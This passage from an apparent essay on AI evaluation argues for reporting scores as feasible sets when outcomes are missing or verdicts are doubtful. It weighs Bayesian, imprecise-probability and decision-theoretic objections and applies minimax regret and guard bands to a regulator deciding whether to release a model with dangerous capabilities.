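Choosing a model takes less evidence than ranking models. If a buyer choosing between A and B would accept a model up to 1 point (five questions) worse than the better one, A needs to be right on only 13 of the 30 disagreements instead of 16. In the F1 study, accepting the same margin reduced the average number of labels needed from 121 to 75. This led to the worse classifier in about 5% of the test runs, but its F1 score was never more than 0.0093 lower.

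This reply doesn't work for a competition with one prize, which needs a winner, or for a developer who wants to claim the top score. A tolerance also has to reflect how much a shortfall would matter to the user, who should set it before seeing the results. Losing one point of accuracy may be trivial for sorting email but serious for reading medical scans.

Two models that the results cannot rank may still differ widely. If A's lead over B lies between −0.5 and +0.8 points, a buyer with a 1-point tolerance can take either model and decide on price. If it lies between −20 and +30 points, the choice could matter a great deal, but a leaderboard that shows only tiers or rank ranges may display both cases the same way. Buyers need the limits on the difference, but a leaderboard of 173 models has 14,878 pairs, so publishing every model's answer to every item is more practical than printing the limits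 for every pair. Buyers can then compare the two or three models they are considering and, if accuracy is what matters to them, recheck only the labels of the items on which those models disagree.

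## Arguments for and against reporting sets

Few published AI evaluations report feasible sets, partly out of habit. Critics also complain that the ranges are too wide to use and don't show how probable each value is, and many researchers believe that readers want one number. The earlier example helps in judging these complaints. On a test of 1,000 items, a model got 800 right and 100 wrong, and the other 100 outcomes are missing. If *q* is its accuracy on the missing items, its overall accuracy is 0.8 + 0.1 × *q*, so the feasible set runs from 80% to 90%.

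### The case for sets

An evaluator who publishes 88.9% for this test has combined 900 observed outcomes with a guess about the other 100, and readers cannot separate the two. If the evaluator publishes the set instead, readers can see which scores are consistent with the observations and that narrowing the set further would require a guess.

Readers who disagree about how the model would have done on the missing items can still agree on the set. Suppose one reader thinks it would have got 20% of them right and another thinks 80%. Their estimates of overall accuracy are 82% and 88%, but both accept that it lies between 80% and 90%. If the model only has to beat 75%, both will conclude that it passes. Manski calls this a "domain of consensus" and adds that scientists who want people to trust their knowledge should be honest about its limits.

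A set also helps evaluators decide what to investigate next. Suppose that, besides the missing outcomes, up to 15 of the 900 recorded verdicts may be wrong, which widens the range to 78.5% to 91.5%. The missing outcomes account for 10 of those 13 points and the doubtful verdicts for 3, so recovering the missing outcomes would usually help more. But someone who needs to know whether accuracy exceeds 79% would do better to check the verdicts first, because if they are all correct, the lower limit rises to 80%. A single score of 88.9% gives evaluators no reason to check anything. Manski raises the same concern about governments, where policymakers who take a prediction as certain see no value in research that would improve it.

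### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Cochran thought that worst-case calculations for surveys gave errors too large to be useful, and the same objection applies to some results in AI evaluation. Because of missing verdicts, one judge's consistency could be between 48.6% and 74.6%, and weak labels put a news classifier's accuracy between 42% and 90%. Other bounds were narrow enough to support a conclusion. The best pass rate on the sound tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 35 points in eight months, even in the least favourable case.

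Whether a set is too wide depends on the question. A range of 80% to 90% is narrow enough for a buyer who needs 75%, but too wide for one comparing the model with a rival known to score 86%. A single score of 88.9% would put the model ahead of the rival, but relying on it means assuming that the missing items were no harder than the rest, and the buyer could not tell from the score that any were missing.

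The complaint is stronger when the extremes are hard to believe. Few people would expect a model that got 89% of the graded items right to fail every ungraded one, so a report that gives only "80% to 90%" omits what most readers could infer, that the score is probably above 80%. Manski quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who observes that most thinkers see no reason to believe only "the least we can get away with" when the evidence justifies believing more.

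Wide sets may also encourage people to dismiss evaluations altogether. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them, since even a bad evaluation gives some information. He also argues that information has no value if it changes nobody's actions. By that test, a set that leaves every decision open is a reason to collect better data. Narrowing the set with an assumption nobody believes would change people's actions for no good reason.

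### Reporting in layers

Evaluators can report several sets, as Molinari recommends, instead of choosing between a range that is too wide and a single number that is too precise. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions from the rows above and adds or strengthens one.

| Assumption | Feasible accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| At most 15 of the 900 recorded verdicts are wrong | 78.5% to 91.5% |
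| All 900 verdicts are right | 80% to 90% |
| The model did no better on the missing items than on the rest | 80% to 88.9% |
| It got at least half of the missing items right | 85% to 88.9% |
| It did exactly as well on the missing items as on the rest | 88.9% |

For someone who needs an accuracy of 84%, whether the model is accurate enough depends on the assumption in the fifth row. The assumption in the fourth row is plausible but doesn't help, because it lowers only the upper limit. This reader should ask what evidence shows that the model got at least half of the missing items right, and could request human grades for a random sample of them.

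Worst-case bounds usually rely on some assumptions, as the first row illustrates. The range of 80% to 90% requires no assumption about the missing outcomes, but it does require assuming that every recorded verdict is correct.

Not all assumptions fit into one sequence. An analyst who thinks the missing items were easier than the rest would reject the fourth row and get a range of 88.9% to 90%. The report then needs two branches below the third row, and readers can choose the one they find more credible.

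### Who chooses the assumptions

Suppose a developer needs a score of 85% to win a contract. The developer works backwards, finds that this requires *q* to be at least 50%, and reports that "on the modest assumption that the model solved half of the missing items", its accuracy is at least 85%. The arithmetic is correct, but the developer chose the assumption to reach 85%, which Manski calls "conflating science and advocacy".

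Developers can also exploit a wide set. On a test of a dangerous ability, a developer usually wants the score to look low. If the model succeeds on 600 of 1,000 tasks, the rate is 60%. If crashes erase the records of 200 successes, the feasible set becomes 40% to 60%, and the developer can truthfully say that only 40% of the tasks are confirmed successes. Readers should look at the upper limit here and ask why so many runs crashed.

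The best protection against choosing assumptions to favor a particular result is to have someone with no stake in the result choose the layers of assumptions before anyone sees the data. Publishing the record for each item also helps, because others can then add rows based on their own assumptions. If the developer must always publish the row that assumes nothing about the missing outcomes, readers can at least see the range of possible scores before any assumptions narrow it.

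Honest experts can also choose ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists have often found this when they ask people to give a range for an unknown quantity, although Manski notes that the result partly depends on how the question is worded. An expert who puts *q* between 50% and 90% may be too confident, so it is sensible to add a row with a wider range.

### Why researchers prefer a single number

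One argument against reporting sets is that clients want a single number. When Manski presented early work on bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In a similar story, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Those who produce the figures can also have private motives for understating uncertainty. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical agencies overstated the quality of their figures partly because doubts could cost them funding.

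Manski sets the private motives aside and asks whether single numbers could benefit society, perhaps because people can't cope with uncertainty. Clinical psychologists recognise an "intolerance of uncertainty", but they associate it with an anxiety disorder that affects only about 3% to 7% of people at some point in their lives. For everyone else, the evidence is mixed. Some psychologists hold that people generally dislike uncertainty, and others that it makes bad events feel worse and good events feel better. When asked how likely something is, people also commonly give answers other than 0 or 100%. Manski concludes that people vary a great deal and that there is no general need for false certainty. This is reasonable, but the evidence is mostly about whether people can tolerate uncertainty, and people who tolerate a range might still misread it.

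Another possible reason is that a single number makes decisions easier. A buyer can assume that 88.9% is true, choose the best model on that basis and save a lot of analysis. Manski works out when this is safe. Measure the value of every outcome from 0 to 1, and let α be the probability that the assumption is true. If it is, the chosen option is worth *v* and the next best is worth *u*. The most that a fuller analysis could gain is

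α*u* + (1 − α) − α*v*,

or nothing if this is negative. With *v* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.5, a buyer who is 80% sure of the assumption has nothing to gain from further analysis, while one who is 50% sure could gain up to 0.30. The shortcut is therefore sensible when the buyer is confident, the options differ clearly and analysis is expensive. But someone who treats the assumption as certain will never pay to test it, and will never spread the risk by using two models.

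Manski finds the third reason, coordination, convincing only where accounts and transactions need agreed figures. The US government cannot divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states using a range for each state's population, so it uses the census estimates even though they contain errors. A contract that pays a developer according to a benchmark score also needs an agreed number. But that number need not be presented as exact. Manski praises an American accounting standard under which an estimate can count as free from error if the accountant clearly describes it as an estimate and explains the limits of the method.

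Scientists sometimes defend a single answer by arguing that simpler hypotheses are better. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, or that choosing them leads to better decisions. The simplest assumption about the test is that the missing items are just like the others, but its simplicity is not evidence that it is true.

### The Bayesian objection

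A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. From this point of view, a feasible set discards information. The model would score 80% only if it failed all 100 missing items and 90% only if it solved them all, but the set treats both scores the same as 85%. Someone who has to weigh the harm a mistake would do also needs to know how probable the mistake is.

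The objection becomes stronger as the unknowns multiply. Suppose the test covers ten equally large subjects, each with a tenth of its outcomes missing. To reach either limit, the model must have failed every missing item in all ten subjects or solved every one. If its accuracy on the missing items is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% in each subject, independently of the others, there is a 95% chance that overall accuracy is between about 83.2% and 86.8%. The feasible set is almost three times as wide. (Independence matters here. If one safety filter caused the missing outcomes in every subject, the ten unknowns would probably rise and fall together.)

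A posterior can describe what the data leave open, but it cannot make them informative. Return to the single unknown *q* and suppose that its prior is uniform, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

posterior of *q* ∝ probability of the data given *q* × prior of *q*.

The data consist of the shares that are right, wrong and missing. Once those shares are fixed, the data are equally probable whatever *q* is, so if the prior treats *q* as independent of the shares, the posterior of *q* is the same as its prior. With unlimited data, we would know that exactly 80% are right, 10% wrong and 10% missing, but the posterior for accuracy (0.8 + 0.1 × *q*) would still be spread evenly from 80% to 90%.

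Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this as "no Bayesian free lunch". A model whose quantities the data cannot identify can always be analysed with a proper prior, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. The next table shows the results of applying three different priors to the same unlimited data.

| Prior for *q* | Average accuracy | Central 95% of the posterior | Chance that accuracy exceeds 85% |
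|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85% | 80.25% to 89.75% | 50% |
| Optimistic (density proportional to *q*⁸) | 89% | 86.6% to 90.0% | 99.8% |
| Pessimistic (density proportional to (1 − *q*)⁸) | 81% | 80.0% to 83.4% | 0.2% |

The optimist and the pessimist are almost certain of contradictory conclusions, and more data of the same kind would never bring them together. Each interval also leaves out part of the feasible set, although the data rule out none of it. In large samples, Bayesian intervals end up inside the feasible set, while a confidence interval has to allow for every value in it. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) analyse this difference in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*.

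The uniform prior is no more neutral than the others. One can also express ignorance by treating every completion as equally likely, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each missing outcome. With unlimited data, about half of the tosses come up "right", and the posterior narrows to exactly 85%. The uniform prior also seems to express complete ignorance, but it gives a ten-point spread.

Bayesians can reply that beliefs about *q* need not be arbitrary. Evaluators may know from earlier tests how models do on items that crash, and a prior is a good way to use that knowledge. The prior can also link *q* to the graded items, so that a high score on those raises the estimate for the missing ones. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone leave unidentified. These advantages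 are real, but evaluators cannot tell from this test's results whether the earlier experience or the link applies to it.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, offer a good compromise. They divide the prior into a part that the data can revise and a part that the data cannot. In the example, the prior on the shares right, wrong and missing is the first part, and the prior on *q* given those shares is the second. The analyst chooses one prior for the first part and allows every possible prior for the second. This gives a lowest and a highest posterior probability for any claim.

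Suppose the 1,000 items are a random sample and we want to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole population of such items. With a flat prior on the three shares, the probability that accuracy exceeds 78% is at least 92%, whatever anyone believes about the missing items. The probability that it exceeds 85% could be anything from almost 0 to almost 100%. These ranges show readers that the data support the first claim, while the second depends on prior beliefs about the missing items.

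Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting these limits alongside or instead of an ordinary posterior. In a standard model of monetary policy, they found that a common set of assumptions about the direction of effects did little to narrow the results, so an ordinary Bayesian analysis depended largely on the part of the prior that the data could not revise.

Allowing every prior may seem as extreme as allowing every completion. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* considers only priors close to a chosen benchmark. Similarly, an evaluator might consider only priors that put the average of *q* between 40% and 60%, which gives an average accuracy of 84% to 86%. An evaluator could also apply Bayesian methods to the set itself, as *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) does, to determine which possibilities the data have ruled out. An analysis of the set needs no prior on the unidentified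 quantity, as *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains.

### Lower and upper probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a single prior is the wrong way to represent ignorance. Isaac Levi argued that when the evidence is poor, a precise probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". For Peter Walley, lack of information was the most important reason to make probabilities imprecise. In imprecise probability, the set of distributions that represents someone's beliefs is called a credal set. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. They satisfy

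upper probability of a claim = 1 − lower probability of its opposite.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, explain that a single distribution cannot distinguish ignorance from indifference based on evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and seen heads half the time gives heads a probability of 50%, and someone who knows nothing about the coin may do the same. Lower and upper probabilities can both be 50% for the first person, while they can be 0 and 100% for the second.

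A feasible set corresponds to the credal set that contains every distribution over the feasible values. In the example, the claim that accuracy is at least 80% has a lower probability of 100%. The claim that accuracy exceeds 85% has a lower probability of 0% and an upper probability of 100%, because some feasible values satisfy it and others do not.

Credal sets can also express knowledge that a feasible set cannot. Suppose an evaluator is at least 90% sure that the model solved half or more of the missing items, and has no other opinion about them. The feasible set is still 80% to 90%, because the remaining doubt excludes nothing. But accuracy of at least 85% now has a lower probability of 90%, and the expected accuracy is at least

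0.8 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 84.5%.

This goes some way towards meeting the Bayesian objection without requiring a full prior.

Even within machine learning, the size of a set is a crude measure of uncertainty. Some classifiers return a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) derives credal sets from the same calculations. In experiments, measures based on these credal sets often gave useful rankings of cases by uncertainty that the number of labels alone could not provide.

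### Elga's case for sharp beliefs

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that imprecise beliefs are always irrational. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to give a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and natural to give a range such as 10% to 80%. But Elga argues that no such range can guide choices sensibly.

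Let H be any claim, for example that the model's accuracy exceeds 85%. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both.

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Anyone with a precise probability for H would accept at least one, because bet A is attractive below 60% and bet B above 40%. But if your probability for H is the range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other. Many rules for imprecise beliefs then allow you to refuse bet A and then bet B. Levi accepted this consequence, but Elga finds it absurd.

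One solution is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga replies that this makes the range pointless. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify valuing a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45.

A better reply is to plan ahead. Suppose you always choose the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff. You know that if you refuse bet A, you will also refuse bet B and end with nothing. If you accept bet A, you will then accept bet B, because it replaces a risky position with a certain $5. So you accept both. Sahlin and Weirich defend this rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the original argument does not refute it, but adds that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

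Elga's argument matters less for published evaluations because it is about what one perfectly rational person should believe and do, while an evaluation has many readers. Its conclusion also allows two rational people to hold different precise probabilities on the same evidence, so an evaluator who accepts it still has no reason to impose one prior on everyone. Readers can apply their own probabilities to a feasible set, but they can't easily remove the evaluator's from a single score.

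### When new information widens the range

The strange advice to avoid information comes from an effect that statisticians call dilation. Suppose you toss two coins independently. The first is fair. The second is bent, and you know only that its chance of heads, *p*, is between 10% and 90%. The chance that the two coins match is

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 50%,

whatever *p* is. Now you see that the first coin landed heads. The coins match only if the second also landed heads, so the chance is *p*, anywhere from 10% to 90%. If the first coin had landed tails, the chance would be 1 − *p*, which has the same range. Your precise 50% was bound to become a wide range, whichever way the coin fell.

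Suppose a bet wins you $15 if the coins match and loses you $10 if they don't. Before you see the first coin, the bet is worth $2.50 on average. Once you see it, the bet's worst-case average is a loss of $7.50, so someone who goes by the worst case would refuse it. That person would pay up to $2.50 to decide before seeing the coin.

Something similar can happen with AI models. If two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If a fair coin decides which answer to use, the chance of using the right one is 50%. Once the coin has picked a model, the chance depends on how reliable that model is on such questions, and that reliability may be largely unknown.

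Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that the wider range is correct, because your ignorance about the bent coin affects the probability only once you see how the fair coin landed. Paying not to see the fair coin is harder to defend, but it results from combining the range with a worst-case rule for choosing. A Bayesian who gives the bent coin a 50% chance of heads avoids the problem, but only by using a number the evidence does not support.

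Dilation does not affect the feasible set for accuracy on a fixed test. Each new label rules out some completions and adds none, so the set can only shrink or stay the same as long as the assumptions hold.

### Cost, misreading and the headline number

Calculating a feasible set usually takes little computation. For missing outcomes, it takes one addition and two divisions. Keeping good records takes more work, since evaluators must log every missing outcome and its cause. Some metrics also take a lot of computation to bound exactly. In ROC-AUC, for example, each missing label doubles the number of possible completions. In such cases, evaluators can publish a wider range that is easier to compute, provided they say that it isn't sharp.

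A more serious problem is that readers used to margins of error may think a set of 80% to 90% will narrow with a larger test, or that the true value is probably near the middle. The set supports neither conclusion. A short explanation of the width, such as "100 outcomes are missing", prevents the first mistake better than the phrase "partially identified". Partisans may also quote whichever end of the set suits them.

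Charts can help, but a familiar design may introduce a prior without anyone noticing. Manski recommends the Bank of England's fan charts, which show forecasts of economic growth as bands of probability. This works when the forecast has a probability distribution. Shading the middle of a feasible set more darkly than its ends implies that the middle is more probable, which the evaluator needs a prior to justify. A plain bar with two marked ends avoids this problem.

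Climate science provides some evidence that public reports can include uncertainty. Manski singles out the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for their attention to uncertainty. But he also finds that researchers who run many climate models usually combine the results into a single projection, partly because they think policymakers require one.

Evaluators can report a headline number along with the set. Manski suggests that the US Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate for each bill and, if it must also give one figure, choose a point between them by a fixed convention. An AI evaluator could write, "Accuracy is between 80% and 90%, or 88.9% if the missing items were like the rest." If a table has room for only one number, "at least 80%" is a sound choice for a useful skill and "up to 90%" for a dangerous one.

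## Choosing an action when a result straddles a threshold

Suppose a regulator wants to restrict any model that can complete more than 25% of a set of dangerous tasks. On a test of 1,000 such tasks, a model succeeds on 100, fails on 600 and refuses the other 300. An attacker might get around the refusals, and the model could then complete anywhere from none to all of those 300 tasks. The feasible set for the share it can complete therefore runs from 10% to 40%, which straddles the threshold.

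If every feasible rate were below 25%, releasing the model would be right, and if every one were above 25%, restricting it would be. The other action would be dominated, meaning never better and sometimes worse, and Manski reports a consensus that nobody should choose a dominated action. When the set straddles 25%, each action is better at some feasible rates, so nobody can call either one optimal. A regulator can at most choose by a reasonable rule.

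Even the two easy cases depend on the assumptions behind the set. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn against considering too few possibilities or too many. If the regulator assumes that attackers can get past at most 100 of the refusals, the set shrinks to between 10% and 20%, and release looks right however harmful a wrong decision would be. If that assumption is false, the regulator has wrongly ruled out restriction. A regulator who ignores good evidence for the assumption makes the opposite error and keeps deliberating over a question that the evidence has settled.

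### Deriving the minimax-regret rule

Let *r* be the model's true rate, *L* and *U* the limits of the feasible set, and *t* the threshold. Suppose that restricting the model has value 0 for every *r*. Suppose also that releasing it has value *c*(*t* − *r*) if *r* is below *t*, because people benefit from using it, and −*h*(*r* − *t*) if *r* is above *t*, because the harm outweighs the benefit. So *h* is the loss from wrongly releasing the model per unit that *r* is above *t*, and *c* is the loss from wrongly restricting it per unit that *r* is below *t*.

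The regret of an action is the difference between its value and the value of the best action at the same rate. A correct decision has no regret. Wrongly releasing the model has the most regret if the true rate is *U*, and wrongly restricting it has the most if the true rate is *L*. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose greatest regret is smaller, so the regulator restricts the model when

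*h*(*U* − *t*) > *c*(*t* − *L*).

Collecting the terms in *t* gives

(*hU* + *cL*)/(*h* + *c*) > *t*.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two limits. In the example, let *c* be 1 unit per percentage point and *h* be 3. Releasing the model could cause a loss of up to 3 × 15 = 45 units and restricting it a loss of up to 15, so the regulator restricts it. The weighted average gives the same answer because it is 32.5%, above the 25% threshold.

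If *h* and *c* are equal, the weighted average is the midpoint of the set, which here is exactly 25%, so the regulator could choose either action. If *h* is 100 times *c*, the average is 39.7%, and the regulator is in effect acting on the upper end of the set. If *c* is far larger than *h*, the regulator is in effect acting on the lower end.

### How the rules compare

The table applies five rules to the set from 10% to 40%, with *h* = 3*c* for the rules that use costs. The regulator restricts the model if the figure in the second column is above the threshold.

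| Rule | Figure to compare | Threshold of 25% | Threshold of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end | 40% | restrict | restrict |
| Lower end | 10% | release | release |
| Midpoint | 25% | tie | release |
| Lowest expected cost, all rates equally likely | 29.0% | restrict | release |
| Minimax regret | 32.5% | restrict | restrict |

The last two rules disagree at a threshold of 30%. The maximum regret is then 30 units for releasing and 20 for restricting, so minimax regret favours restricting. But under the uniform prior, the rate has only a one-in-three chance of being above 30%, so releasing has lower regret on average.

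A different prior can also change the answer at 25%. A regulator who gives a 90% chance to a rate of 10% and a 10% chance to a rate of 40% expects a loss of 4.5 units from releasing and 13.5 from restricting. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, find this approach appealing only when the prior has a credible basis.

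In this example, acting on the upper end is the same as following the maximin rule, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Abraham Wald studied this rule in the statistical decision theory he developed in the 1940s. Restricting is always worth 0, while releasing could be worth less than 0 whenever *U* is above the threshold, so the regulator restricts regardless of *L*, *h* and *c*. If the feasible set ran from 0% to 25.1%, a maximin regulator would still restrict the model, although the loss from wrongly releasing it would be at most 0.3 units and the loss from wrongly restricting it could be 25.

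The statistician Leonard Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic" and proposed what became minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Manski points out that the two rules agree when the best achievable value is the same at every rate. A regulator who counts only the losses from mistakes and leaves out the benefits of releasing a safe model is therefore using minimax regret, even if the calculation looks like maximin.

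The regulator can also use partial knowledge about probabilities, which plain maximin ignores, by comparing worst-case *expected* values, as in the reply to Elga's two bets. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this version of maximin a formal foundation in 1989. Suppose the true rate is either 10% or 40%, and the regulator puts the probability of 40% somewhere between 5% and 20%. The expected value of releasing the model is lowest when that probability is 20%, where it is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 45 = 3 units. This is better than 0, so the regulator releases the model.

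A weakness of minimax regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that an option nobody would choose can change the choice between two others. Suppose the regulator could also let the developer publish the model's weights, which would be worth 60 units if the rate is 10% and −100 if it is 40%. The greatest regret from restricting the model is now 60, because the regulator could miss out on those 60 units. The greatest regret is 45 for releasing the model and 100 for publishing the weights, so the regulator switches from restricting to releasing. The sensible precaution is to fix the list of options in advance and leave out any that the regulator would never allow.

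### When costs are not linear or people disagree about them

The weighted average is reliable only if losses rise in proportion to the distance from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 35%. With *h* = 3*c*, the largest possible loss is 15 units from releasing the model and 25 from restricting it, so the regulator releases it. But if a model that can complete 38% of the tasks can also carry out a whole attack unaided, releasing it could do another 100 units of harm. The largest possible loss from releasing the model is then 115 units, so the regulator should restrict it, although the weighted average is still 32.5%, below the threshold.

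Minimax regret itself still works in this case, because the regulator can compare the two worst losses directly. If every wrong release causes one fixed loss and every wrong restriction causes another, only those two amounts matter, not the width of the straddling set. If losses sometimes fall as the rate rises, perhaps because a more capable model also helps defenders, the worst case may lie between the ends of the set, so the regulator has to check every feasible rate.

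Disagreement about the costs is harder to resolve, but often people need to agree on very little. The regulator restricts the model when

*h*/*c* > (*t* − *L*)/(*U* − *t*).

For the set from 10% to 40% and a threshold of 25%, the right-hand side is 1, so anyone who thinks a unit of wrongful release is worse than a unit of wrongful restriction will restrict. With a threshold of 35%, the right-hand side is 5, so a person who puts *h*/*c* at 2 will release and one who puts it at 10 will restrict.

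Publishing this critical ratio shows that their dispute is about values. Manski likewise leaves it to society to decide how to value outcomes and to researchers to work out what is possible. Better evidence can still end the dispute. If it lowered the upper limit to 36%, the critical ratio would rise to 25 and both would release the model.

### Splitting the decision

Manski developed these methods for public policy. A typical case is a health agency choosing between two treatments for a large group of similar patients. Suppose the evidence puts the average benefit of treatment A between 0.40 and 0.50, and that of treatment B between 0.35 and 0.90. An agency that follows maximin chooses A, because its lower limit is higher. An agency that follows minimax regret chooses B, because B could fall short of A by at most 0.15 (0.50 − 0.35), while A could fall short of B by as much as 0.50 (0.90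 − 0.40).

The agency can do better still by giving B to some patients and A to the rest. Manski shows that the share receiving B should be

(*U*_B − *L*_A)/[(*U*_B − *L*_A) + (*U*_A − *L*_B)],

which is 77% here. The greatest regret falls from 0.15 to about 0.12 per patient. If society values average benefit on a logarithmic scale, so that each further gain counts for less, the share falls to 65%. The maximin choice stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the outcomes.

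Some people object that similar patients should get the same treatment. Manski replies that they all have the same chance of receiving each treatment, although he accepts that they end up being treated differently. Splitting patients between treatments also works as an experiment, so the agency can use what it learns from earlier groups to decide how to treat later ones. Manski calls this adaptive diversification.

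Manski has also applied minimax regret to vaccination, drug doses and climate policy. Trials had tested only a few doses of a drug, but he could bound the effects of other doses by assuming that benefits and side effects both increase with the dose. A clinician may then reasonably choose a dose that no trial has tested.

A regulator could split a release in a similar way. If harms and benefits are proportional to the number of users, giving access to a random quarter of applicants lowers the greatest regret in the original example from 15 units under full restriction to 11.25. Proportionality is doubtful for dangerous abilities, since one attacker may do most of the harm. The regulator would usually be safer giving access to users it has vetted than choosing them at random.

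### Judging a decision procedure before seeing the data

So far we have treated the limits of the set as exact. In practice they are estimated from a finite sample, so the regulator may also make the wrong decision by chance. Dominitz and Manski propose that machine-learning researchers use statistical decision theory to evaluate predictive algorithms. Researchers usually train an algorithm on one sample and score it on data they held back. Under the proposal, they would calculate its average performance over all the training samples it might have received. They would repeat this for every population that might have produced the training data and every population in which it might be used.

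Their first example is an algorithm that makes a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" in 60% of cases and that, because training samples vary, the algorithm learns to predict "yes" from only 80% of them. It is wrong 44% of the time on average, while always predicting "yes" would be wrong 40% of the time. Its regret is the difference, 4 points, which equals the 20% chance that it learns to predict "no" times the 20 points that predicting "no" adds to the error rate. The researcher repeats the calculation for each feasible population and judges the algorithm by its greatest regret.

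A release procedure can be judged in the same way, by multiplying the chance of each mistake by the loss it would cause. Manski contrasts this with conventional hypothesis tests, which usually allow a 5% chance of one kind of error and a 10% to 20% chance of the other, however large the losses are. In the original example, a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a model with a rate of 40% gives a regret of 2.25 units, while a 20% chance of wrongly restricting one with a rate of 10% gives a regret of 3 units.

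Another of Dominitz and Manski's examples concerns missing outcomes. The researcher must predict an average with a single number, and the penalty is the square of the error. Errors in either direction count equally, so they use the midpoint of the estimated feasible set. Its greatest regret is

¼(*a*²/*K* + *m*²),

where *K* is the number of observed outcomes, *a* is the share of outcomes that are observable and *m* is the share that are missing. For the dangerous-task test, *K* is 700, *a* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.3. The square root of the result, a typical error in the worst case, is 15.06 points. With ten times as many tasks and the same refusal rate, it would be 15.01 points. Halving the refusal rate on the original 1,000 tasks would reduce it to 7.6.

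Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that such calculations are often demanding and exact solutions exist only for some problems. Their proposal also requires researchers to say which future populations they consider possible, which is difficult when they are evaluating a general-purpose model.

### Guard bands

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a standard guide in measurement science also known as JCGM 106, explains how to decide whether a product meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. The simplest rule is to accept any item whose measured value is within the limit. If the measured value is right at the limit, this decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

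To reduce that risk, the inspector can set a stricter limit for measured values than for true ones. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band. If the band is twice as wide as the standard uncertainty of the measurement, and measurement errors follow a bell curve, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the specification.

The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit when a wrongful penalty is the greater concern. In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more.

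Reducing one kind of mistake this way increases the other. The guide describes a factory where 10 in every 100 resistors are faulty. Inspection with a small guard band lets one faulty resistor through but also rejects seven good ones. A more accurate instrument reduces both kinds of mistake. In another of the guide's cases, reducing the uncertainty to a fifth of its original value lowers the risk of false acceptance from 0.1% to 0.04% and the risk of false rejection from 1.5% to 0.07%.

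An AI evaluator can use a guard band for the sampling error at the upper end of a feasible set, but can't simply put one around the midpoint. OIML assumes that a probability distribution describes the uncertainty and that the inspector has already corrected for known systematic errors, and the evaluator has neither a distribution nor a correction for the 300 refusals. If the 1,000 tasks are a random sample and the threshold refers to the model's true rate on all such tasks, a cautious regulator could require the upper end to be at most 22.4%, two standard errors below the threshold, before releasing the model. With 10,000 tasks, the limit would be 24.1%.

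### Testing more and acting provisionally

The regulator can also postpone the decision and ask for more evidence. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (2023), Manski argues that identification problems are generally a deeper source of uncertainty than sampling error. Here the identification problem comes from the refusals, so evaluators could give the refused tasks to a version of the model without safety training. The table shows what the regulator would do after different kinds of further testing, again with a threshold of 25% and *h* = 3*c*.

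| Further testing | Feasible set | Weighted average | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% to 40% | 32.5% | restrict |
| 9,000 more tasks with the same shares of successes, failures and refusals | 10% to 40% | 32.5% | restrict |
| 150 of the refused tasks, with 30 successes | 13% to 28% | 24.3% | release |
| All 300 refused tasks, with 60 successes | 16% | 16% | release |

If the feasible set is narrow and sampling error is the main doubt, more tasks of the same kind would help. If the set is wide because the answer key is unreliable, experts need to recheck the key. If it is wide because the grader makes mistakes, people need to check a random sample of the grader's verdicts.

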